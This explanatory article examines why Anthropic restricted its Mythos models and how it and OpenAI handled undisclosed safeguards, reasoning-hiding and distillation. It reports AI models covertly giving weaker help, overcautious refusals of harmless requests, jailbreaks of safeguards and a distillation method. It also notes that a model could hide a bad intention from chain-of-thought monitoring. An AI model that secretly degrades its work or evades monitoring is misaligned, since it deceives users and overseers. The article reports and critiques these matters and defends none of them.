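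*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

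People who work on software security disagreed about how new Mythos Preview's abilities were. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. On launch day, the developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Mohammad Ahmad argued in The Conversation that the model is a threat but does not fundamentally change cybersecurity (*Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat*, 2026).

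Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, had told TechCrunch in March that he always asks whether an AI tool has found something an attacker could exploit "in a very meaningful way", alone or as part of a chain. If anything, that criterion supports Anthropic's decision, because Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in building and chaining exploits.

The skeptics' best evidence was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos in a UK government test of a complete attack. OpenAI released it, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI attributed the apparent tie partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. On newer benchmarks, the version that Glasswing partners received was clearly ahead. These results rebut the claim that the two models were equal, but Anthropic may still have overestimated how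 much harm a public release would do. Nobody can measure that harm because Anthropic never released the model publicly.

### A shortage of computing capacity

The best evidence for a shortage is a draft blog post about Mythos that Anthropic accidentally made public in March. The Information reported that the draft described a "large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before anyone had questioned its motives for the restriction.

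Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Its annualized sales more than doubled in the first two months of 2026, to $19 billion, and its overloaded servers made its services less reliable. According to CEO Interviews, a site that summarizes executives' public remarks, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth in computing, but that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. The Financial Times reported that a general release would wait until Anthropic could serve the model reliably.

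When Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more companies to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 120 organizations, the White House objected over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials including David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

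Anthropic rejected this explanation. Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the company had attributed the restriction purely to safety, though Anthropic's system card attributed the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills. Amodei denied that capacity was the constraint, and a spokesperson said that "Compute is not a constraint," as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the spokesperson was responding to a report about adding companies to Glasswing. Serving 70 more companies takes far less capacity than serving the public, so the statement could be true even if Anthropic lacked the capacity for a public release.

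A shortage of computers is also only a partial explanation. It could account for the small number of partners, but not for Anthropic's rule that they use Mythos Preview only for security. A company short of computers can raise its price, cap each customer's usage or start a waiting list, and still let customers use the model for whatever they like. Anthropic also offered its partners enough credits to buy 800 billion tokens of output at the list price.

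### Distillation, large customers and publicity

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought Anthropic held the model back because of genuine security concerns, scarce computing capacity, a wish to protect it against Chinese distillation and a focus on business customers. He made this argument in *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), published the day after the launch.

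Distillation requires a large number of a model's answers, which a rival will struggle to collect when only about 50 known organizations have access. *Release tension*, an article about staggered releases, says "that which is locked up is harder to steal". Anthropic clearly cared about the problem. In February, it complained of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese labs, and in June it included a safeguard against distillation when it released a model of this class to the public. But the threat hadn't kept Anthropic from selling its earlier models to everyone, and Anthropic did not mention it in the April announcement. Distillation may have been one more reason to restrict the model, but there is no public evidence that it would have been enough alone.

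In April, TechCrunch questioned whether Anthropic was restricting the model for the public's good or its own, and suggested that the focus on large enterprises hinted at motives beyond security. Nolan (2026) pointed out in Fortune that some customers might pay a premium for Mythos, and that the launch brought Anthropic closer to the enterprise and security buyers it wanted. Some of the partners mattered to Anthropic in other ways. Amazon, Google and Broadcom had recently made deals to supply it with computing capacity, and JPMorgan's chief executive appeared on stage with Amodei in May, during a series of Anthropic announcements aimed at Wall Street.

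However, anyone trying to protect the world's most widely used software would have picked many of the same companies. The terms were also a poor way to make money from those companies, because Anthropic's growth came largely from its coding tools and partners could not use its best coding model for ordinary programming. Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, according to CEO Interviews. He had an interest in saying so, but the terms make his claim easy to believe.

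As with GPT-2 seven years earlier, the announcement brought the company enormous attention. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an emergency meeting about the model while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Publicity is the hardest motive to rule out, but it doesn't fully explain the decision. Anthropic gave the model to AISI and to partners that included Google, a direct competitor, and any of them could have exposed false claims about it.

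### What the June release showed

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, well below the $25 and $125 it had set for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners, are two versions of a new model, separate from Mythos Preview. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

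Critics took the release as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated in April. Nine weeks after calling a model too dangerous for general use, the company was selling one built on even stronger abilities to anyone who would pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. *Behold Mythos!* reported that some skeptics saw an effort to persuade the market, but it called the release in two versions reasonable.

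Anthropic credited better safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Nolan that the company was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains that AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and that any request they flag as related to hacking goes to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and distillation. Another safeguard, which concerned the development of frontier AI, was at first hidden from the users it affected.

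In test results Anthropic published, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when testers did not try to get around its hacking safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress toward one in a brief early trial. Opus 4.6, which was on public sale in April, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, so the protections had changed. The public did not get the ability that Anthropic had withheld. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

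That defense depends on the safeguards holding. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson called the cautious rollout justified but warned that users can break safeguards, and wrote that someone apparently did so soon after the release. Quartz (2026) reported that a US export-control order then took both models off the market within days of their launch.

Critics could also ask why Anthropic didn't build these safeguards sooner. The company admits it made them broader than ideal so it could release Fable 5 quickly. The safeguards send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. If such broad safeguards were good enough in June, they might have been good enough in April. Anthropic had planned to refine them on a weaker model first, which is a sensible way to prepare for determined attackers, but it's hard to say from outside how much of the nine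 weeks that took. To settle the question, someone would have to run June's attacks against the classifiers Anthropic had in April.

The release date doesn't show which explanation is right, because so much else changed over the same weeks. Defenders had used their head start. Most of the one to three months that Amodei thought rivals needed to catch up had passed, which weakened the safety case for waiting and strengthened the commercial case for selling. The leaked draft had made efficiency a condition of general release, and the new model's lower price suggests that it was cheaper to run, though a lower price doesn't prove lower costs.

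Capacity was still tight in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for usage separately until there was "sufficient capacity". A shortage in June makes one in April more likely. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 despite the shortage, which makes a lack of capacity less convincing as the only reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

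Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 is better evidence of its reasons than the date. Mythos 5 has the same weights and price as Fable 5, so it should cost about as much to serve, yet Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners. A shortage of computers can't explain that difference. Distillation can't either, since Anthropic could have lifted the hacking safeguards for everyone and kept the distillation safeguard. The restriction continued in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, the skill Epoch AI had found least clearly new, but still blocked riskier requests. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify.

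If Anthropic had only pretended to worry about hacking, it would have had little reason to keep that restriction for so long. But in April it withheld the whole model, not just its hacking skills, and the leaked draft suggests that it would have delayed a general release because of cost even if the model had been harmless. Its handling of Mythos 5 suggests that it would also have kept the hacking skills from the public even if it had had enough computing power. The April decision therefore seems to have had mixed motives, and danger and cost may each have been enough to keep Mythos Preview off general sale.

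## What happened when users found restrictions they had not been told about?

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it announced the restriction together with the model, so critics could question its reasons from the first day. In two other cases, people found the restrictions themselves. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI was passing some of their emotional messages to a model they had not chosen. In June 2026, readers of a very long system card found a passage in which Anthropic explained that Claude Fable 5 would give certain AI developers weaker help without telling them. Both companies gave safety reasons and had published something about the restrictions before the complaints began, but neither told users when they were affected.

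### How ChatGPT users found the safety router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT, which is software that reads a conversation and chooses which model will answer. OpenAI first used it to send harder questions to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. On September 2, it announced a second use in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, for example when its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better in its tests. The post did not explain how users would know when the model had been switched.

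On September 27, a thread on X pointed out that some ChatGPT replies came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. Users could tell from technical data behind the replies, which identified the model that had written each one. A day later, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* to find what triggered the switch. Expressions of affection did, and so did questions about the chatbot's persona, which the user had named Nexus. The selected model answered when the user asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply, but the safety model answered when the user added a compliment and the name Nexus to the same request.

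Those 48 exchanges are weak evidence of how the router handled other users' messages. They came from one person with an unusual way of talking to the chatbot, and earlier messages in the conversation may have influenced the result. But they show the router reacting to messages with no sign of distress, and The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system, which might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

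Lex accused OpenAI of making up a justification afterward, because its wording changed from "acute distress" to "sensitive and emotional topics" once users found the router. The September 2 post only partly supports that charge. OpenAI had written about sensitive conversations in general and given acute distress as an example, so it had never promised to limit the router to emergencies. Still, most readers would have pictured someone in crisis, not someone thanking a chatbot. OpenAI had also promised a reasoning model, but users found a different model.

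Paying subscribers were the angriest. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One wrote that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber on OpenAI's forum complained that they could not keep a chat on GPT-4o despite paying for it. Lex, a user giving a personal reading of the law, argued that OpenAI was delivering a different product from the one the user had selected, which might be a deceptive trade practice under laws such as Australia's consumer law.

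In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, according to The Decoder, affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. The company withdrew the update within days. People who formed strong attachments to the chatbot seemed especially vulnerable, and they were also the most likely to switch off a router that moved them off GPT-4o. That is a decent safety argument for refusing an opt-out, at least for some users, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't put a small label on each rerouted reply. A label might have upset a person in distress, though Turley's statement didn't make that argument.

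### How the routing changed

OpenAI adjusted the router on October 3, less than a week after the complaints began. It had trained GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's faster default model, to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), that model now did as well as the reasoning model in such conversations, so the router would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant to get people help sooner. OpenAI did not change how it notified users, and ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

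OpenAI published evidence for its approach on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the kind of problem. The experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI itself defined what counted as a good answer, with their advice. But the difference between the models is large and supports moving a person in crisis from GPT-4o to the newer one.

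The ratings can't show whether the router picked the right messages. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations, it had to "tolerate some false positives". OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages, or five in every 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would also flag about 100 harmless messages. So even a very good detector would mostly flag people who were fine, and many of them would feel misjudged. The post doesn't give the router's error rate or say how many messages it moved.

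In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to its Go plan to reasoning models. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI told Wired that these users preferred the standard chat experience, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The same article also cited the expense, as the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent. It added that the rollback ended the routing of distressed users on those plans.

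If the default model was as good as OpenAI had claimed in October, free users lost little when OpenAI removed the router for them. It stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could still choose older models, so the router had more requests to reroute among them. The subscribers who had complained about the router therefore kept it, and its removal for free users had nothing to do with the complaints. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which ended the argument over who could stay on that model.

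### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In its launch post for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users each time its classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation passed a request to Opus 4.8. The company expected this in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

The post left out a fourth area, which Anthropic described only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. When a user asked for help developing a frontier language model, such as with the systems that train one or the chips that run it, Fable 5 would answer the request itself instead of passing it to another model. But Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model, which would make the answer less effective, and the user would see no message about it.

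Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also said that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms. It admitted it was uncertain how severe the first risk was. Elsewhere in the card, it judged the underlying model to be well below its own engineers' level and reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could credit to AI. A model can help a rival a great deal without reaching either threshold, but section 1.5 does not estimate how much it would help.

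The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. This reassured few researchers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, describes conversations with friends who do safety research. Almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Much of their work, such as training models to behave safely or studying how models work internally, resembles what a frontier developer does.

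On this account, the safeguard could slow safety research even if it never directly affected a safety researcher. This was a fear expressed within a day of the launch, not a measured effect. The essay also argues, independently of that fear, that users can't report mistakes made by a safeguard they can't see. Users had often told Anthropic when Claude refused a harmless request, and the company had used those reports to make its safeguards more precise. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden safeguard over time, and users who noticed worse answers couldn't have told this apart from an ordinary decline in quality.

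### What Lambert, Ball and Howard objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours, from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company already had a weak reputation for openness about product changes. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that it quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that made it perform worse.

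Nathan Lambert, who builds and studies open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the filters for hacking and biology, although they seemed oversensitive, because Anthropic told users about them. He asked why the company didn't use the same kind of filter for frontier AI development if it thought that was dangerous too. He saw the inconsistency as a sign that Anthropic was protecting its lead. He added that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is itself a misaligned AI.

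Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more worried about the reputation of safety work in general. He thought the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, thought Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he proposed instead that the leading lab promise not to use its top model for frontier work and that everyone else have access to it.

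A visible message would address much of Lambert and Ball's objection to secrecy, but not Howard's objection to the restriction itself.

The essayist, who knew and respected people at Anthropic, had not seen any employee publicly defend the policy in the first 24 hours, and so tried to construct a defense for them. The most plausible one was that people who try to get around a safeguard learn from each refusal, and a hidden safeguard gives them less to learn from. But the essayist also argued that if hiding a safeguard makes it stronger, Anthropic should have hidden the ones against hacking first, since the danger there was greater.

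### The apology and the reason for secrecy

On June 10, one day after the launch, Anthropic told Wired and Fortune that it would stop hiding the safeguard. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and show a notice each time. Developers who reach Claude through their own software would get a reason for any refusal.

Anthropic explained the trade-off in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can test a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. A company can target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, so it catches fewer harmless requests. Anthropic said it chose an invisible one so that it could release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

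This also resolves the essay's difficulty, though it reflects poorly on Anthropic. The company had robust, visible safeguards for hacking and biology but did not want to wait for one for frontier AI development. Concern about other developers may have been the reason for the restriction, but by Anthropic's account, it hid the restriction mostly because of the launch schedule. The system card had included only the first reason.

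Anthropic warned that notifying users might come with more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. One person who commented on the essay had already seen an apparent false positive when Fable 5 passed a request to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter wrote that the quality of the work was high and that, without the notice, there would have been no way to know about the switch. One anecdote can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that even a skilled user may not be able to spot a switch from the answer alone.

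### What Anthropic rewrote in section 1.5

Anthropic (2026) published a revised system card on June 11. The main differences in the passage on frontier language models are these:

| | Original, June 9 | Revised, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | Fable 5, with reduced effectiveness | Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; for outside developers, a refusal unless they set up a fallback |
| What the user learns | Nothing | In the apps, which model answered; for developers, the category of the refusal |
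| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No estimate |
| Work it should leave alone | "the vast majority of coding work" | "the vast majority of AI development or research" |
| Concern about less careful developers | Stated, with uncertainty about its severity | Unchanged |
| Terms of service | A reason for the safeguard | Unchanged |
| Models' ability to speed up their own development | Given as the occasion for the safeguard | Removed |

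Anthropic changed the method but kept the argument. The sentences about other developers and the terms of service are almost identical in the two versions. Anthropic responded to the people who had complained by replacing a number with a vaguer reassurance about AI research. It warned that the visible classifiers would make more mistakes than the hidden safeguard, but readers can't tell from the revised section alone how many more.

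The revised card's changelog records that Anthropic changed how the safeguards behave as well as how the card describes them. That is much better than an unannounced edit, but the changelog doesn't reprint the old wording. Readers can compare the two versions mainly because critics had copied the original passage into their essays.

Anthropic also gave Fortune a reason that appears in neither version of the passage. It said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI, for example by optimizing their chips, and so reduce the advantage of the US and its allies. A reason given after a controversy deserves some suspicion, though this one at least fits the original text, which included chip design among its examples. But with safety, contract terms and national security all offered as reasons, it is hard to tell which one determines the safeguard's limits.

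### A rule against copying video games

In October 2026, Anthropic again imposed a restriction without announcing it first. Game developers found Claude refusing to work on their projects. A user called Chasm then discovered an instruction that Anthropic's servers had been sending to Claude Code since about October 27. It allowed original games, games in an existing genre and games based on the user's own designs, but told Claude not to recreate a specific existing game, "even if it is renamed or called original". According to Chasm's post, which appears in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), users had no setting to turn the instruction off.

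Anthropic had given no official explanation, so Parreno linked the rule to a safety check that the company had announced mainly to address cyberattacks. On October 30, Anthropic employee Addy Osmani gave the actual reason in a post on X, which *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) quotes in full. Osmani wrote that using Claude to infringe intellectual property broke the company's usage policy, so Anthropic had added two sentences to the instructions for its Opus 5.5 model. Osmani invited developers to get in touch if Claude refused to work on a project that was their own.

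Developers kept complaining. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* collected several reports that Claude now also refused reverse engineering, which means taking finished software apart to see how it works. By November 5 Anthropic had softened the rule. Claude would now respond to a request for a copy by offering to build an original game in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

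Osmani did not present the copyright rule as a safety measure, even though an outsider had already explained it that way. The episode also suggests that the habit of not telling users about restrictions has little to do with safety. Anthropic did not announce its rule about video games, although publishing it in full would not have helped anyone do anything dangerous.

### What the complaints achieved

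Under pressure, Anthropic gave users of Fable 5 notice of the restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out that the restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be far better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

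ChatGPT users got less, because although Turley explained the rerouting within about a day, OpenAI neither labeled rerouted messages nor let users opt out. OpenAI later changed the router because it had a better default model and, in December, for a reason it described as user preference and others described as cost. The game developers got the most substantive result, since Anthropic changed what Claude would do for them within about a week of Osmani's post.

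The three groups wanted different things, and some requests were harder to grant than others. Anthropic already had a visible fallback for hacking and biology and could extend it to AI development. The game rule was two sentences long. To satisfy users who were mostly not vulnerable, OpenAI would have had to let some vulnerable people return to a model that its own tests showed was worse for them. The critics of Fable 5 also included well-known researchers and a former White House adviser, whose good opinion a safety-focused company needs. The ChatGPT complaints came largely from ordinary subscribers on Reddit and X.

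In August 2026, as in 2025, ChatGPT subscribers questioned which model they were getting. Paying subscribers reported that ChatGPT was answering them with a small model, GPT-5.5 mini, while the interface still displayed the name of the stronger one they had selected. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's representative replied that access to some models could depend on "account activity", even with a paid subscription, and that the company was "unable to provide additional details about these checks". The reply closed the thread. OpenAI did not give a safety rationale this time.

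It's hard to say how much trust either company lost. Some AI researchers plainly lost confidence, but the people who post about such things are not typical customers, so their posts don't show what the rest thought. Not all of those who posted were upset, either. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, praised Fable 5's performance and did not dwell on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the release exciting and the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

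ChatGPT users found a model's name in technical data, and Chasm found the text of a rule. Fable 5's critics, however, learned of its safeguard by reading Anthropic's system card, not by catching it at work. Leaving the passage out would have been a gamble, since employees knew about the safeguard and an accusation of sabotage would have been much harder to answer if the company had never mentioned it. But leaving it out might also have prevented the backlash in June, and a cynical executive could conclude that disclosure was the mistake. Outsiders who want disclosure therefore have to be careful to criticize the restriction, or the way a company buried it, and not the disclosure itself.

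### Who is owed an explanation?

In its apology, Anthropic told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The usual argument for this is that customers pay for a named product and rely on it. If they don't know that a different model answered, they may waste money and draw wrong conclusions from bad output when they could have rephrased the request, reported an error or gone to a competitor. Lex made this kind of complaint about ChatGPT, and it would hold even if OpenAI's safety reasons were excellent.

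A company that restricts its product on safety grounds also seems to owe something to people who don't use it. It is claiming to restrict one person to protect others, most of whom are not its customers. If Anthropic is right about careless developers, a weak safeguard puts everyone at risk, and if it is wrong, it has held back useful research, including safety research, for nothing. The essay on silent safeguards makes a related point about power: a few people at one company had decided, more or less overnight, that AI research belonged in the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Such a decision would affect many people, very few of whom could cancel a subscription in response.

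The opposing view is that a private company can choose what to sell. Even Lambert, though angry, thought Anthropic was acting within its rights. A full account of how a safeguard detects misuse would also show people how to avoid it. That is a good reason to keep detection methods secret, but not to withhold a restriction's purpose or a rough figure for how often it applies. Anthropic evidently agreed, since it published both on June 9.

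Both companies had explained more to the public than to their customers. OpenAI published its clinicians' ratings, but subscribers had to ask ChatGPT which model was answering. Anthropic described its safeguard in a public document but concealed it from the person typing the request. Neither explanation can replace the other, because a customer mainly needs to know, at the time, that a restriction has applied, while the public needs the reasons and enough evidence to test them. Anthropic's reversal gave customers that notice, but the same revision deleted the only figure for the safeguard's reach, which had been in section 1.5.

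## When a restriction also holds back rivals, which reasons do companies give?

Anthropic designed the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to give other AI developers weaker help, and presented it as a way to prevent harm. Several restrictions that are more common also hold back rivals and can also be defended as preventing harm. Companies hide their models' reasoning, forbid customers to train competing models on the output, turn away customers in China and keep their best models' weights private. Companies gain commercially from all these restrictions, so the more useful questions are which reasons they acknowledge and whether those reasons fit what they restrict.

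### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

When OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024, it hid their raw chain of thought from users. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI said it had weighed factors including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. It said monitoring would work only if the model was free to "express its thoughts in unaltered form", so it could not train the model to keep those thoughts polite or within policy. It also did not want users to see the unfiltered result.

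The monitoring argument has merit. If users could read the model's raw reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the embarrassing passages out of it. A model trained that way might keep a bad intention but stop writing it down, so reading its reasoning would reveal much less. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* lists this fear and the competitive one as OpenAI's two major incentives for withholding it.

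But monitoring doesn't explain everything OpenAI hid. People who used o1 in ChatGPT saw a summary of its reasoning. Developers who used the model through the API, which lets other software send it requests, got no summary, as Asimov Addendum points out, although they paid for every token of the reasoning. A summary that was safe for the general public was presumably safe for developers too. A rival would use the API to collect answers in bulk, so competitive advantage explains the difference better than safety does.

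Willison, who builds software on such models, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in. He was "not at all happy" with the decision. He could run a complicated prompt and pay for the reasoning, but he couldn't see how the model reached its answer, which felt to him like a big step backward. OpenAI suggested that developers allow about 25,000 tokens for reasoning on suitable prompts, so they could pay much more for the hidden reasoning than for the text they could see.

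In February 2025, OpenAI partly relaxed its restriction on showing models' reasoning, shortly after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its thinking in full. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning but still withheld the raw text, which preserved its option of monitoring that text. It could probably have shown more from the start while still withholding the raw text.

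Google's Gemini models at first showed users their reasoning and then stopped, likely for fear of distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. By 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld raw reasoning by default, while open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, displayed it. The fear of distillation had some basis, since OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking the API to get at its hidden reasoning.

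### How distillation works

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own weaker model to give similar answers to the same prompts. If the saved answers include the reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also score the weaker model's attempts, and further training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

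Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek of using Claude in both ways. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A developer can collect plausible reasoning this way without seeing the hidden original.

Anthropic later compared training a model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with training it on summaries of that reasoning, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The model scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8 percent when trained on the summaries. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but without the model's score before training, it's hard to say what share of the benefit a copier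 loses.

Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that major AI companies routinely distill their own best models into cheaper ones, as Google does for Gemini Flash, and that academics commonly distill companies' models for research. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method, but it objected to three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, only about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

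Distillation threatens revenue because one company pays for the research and the computers, and another gets much of the resulting ability for a fraction of the cost and can charge less for it. Anthropic's safety argument is less direct and depends on the claim that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as building biological weapons. That claim is plausible because the classifiers that screen requests are separate from the model whose answers the distiller collects, and a distiller who wants coding ability has little reason to collect refusals.

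Anthropic also argued on national security grounds that foreign labs can pass what they copy to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* supports this with a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The military wanted AI for uses including command, surveillance and targeting, and sought it partly through DeepSeek's models. The requests show demand, but not how much distillation added to what the military could get without it.

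### What Anthropic said about its defenses

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The first reason it gave for its concern was that distillation lets companies build models close to the frontier, which in practice they have released without comparably strong safeguards. As an example, it accused Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading US models.

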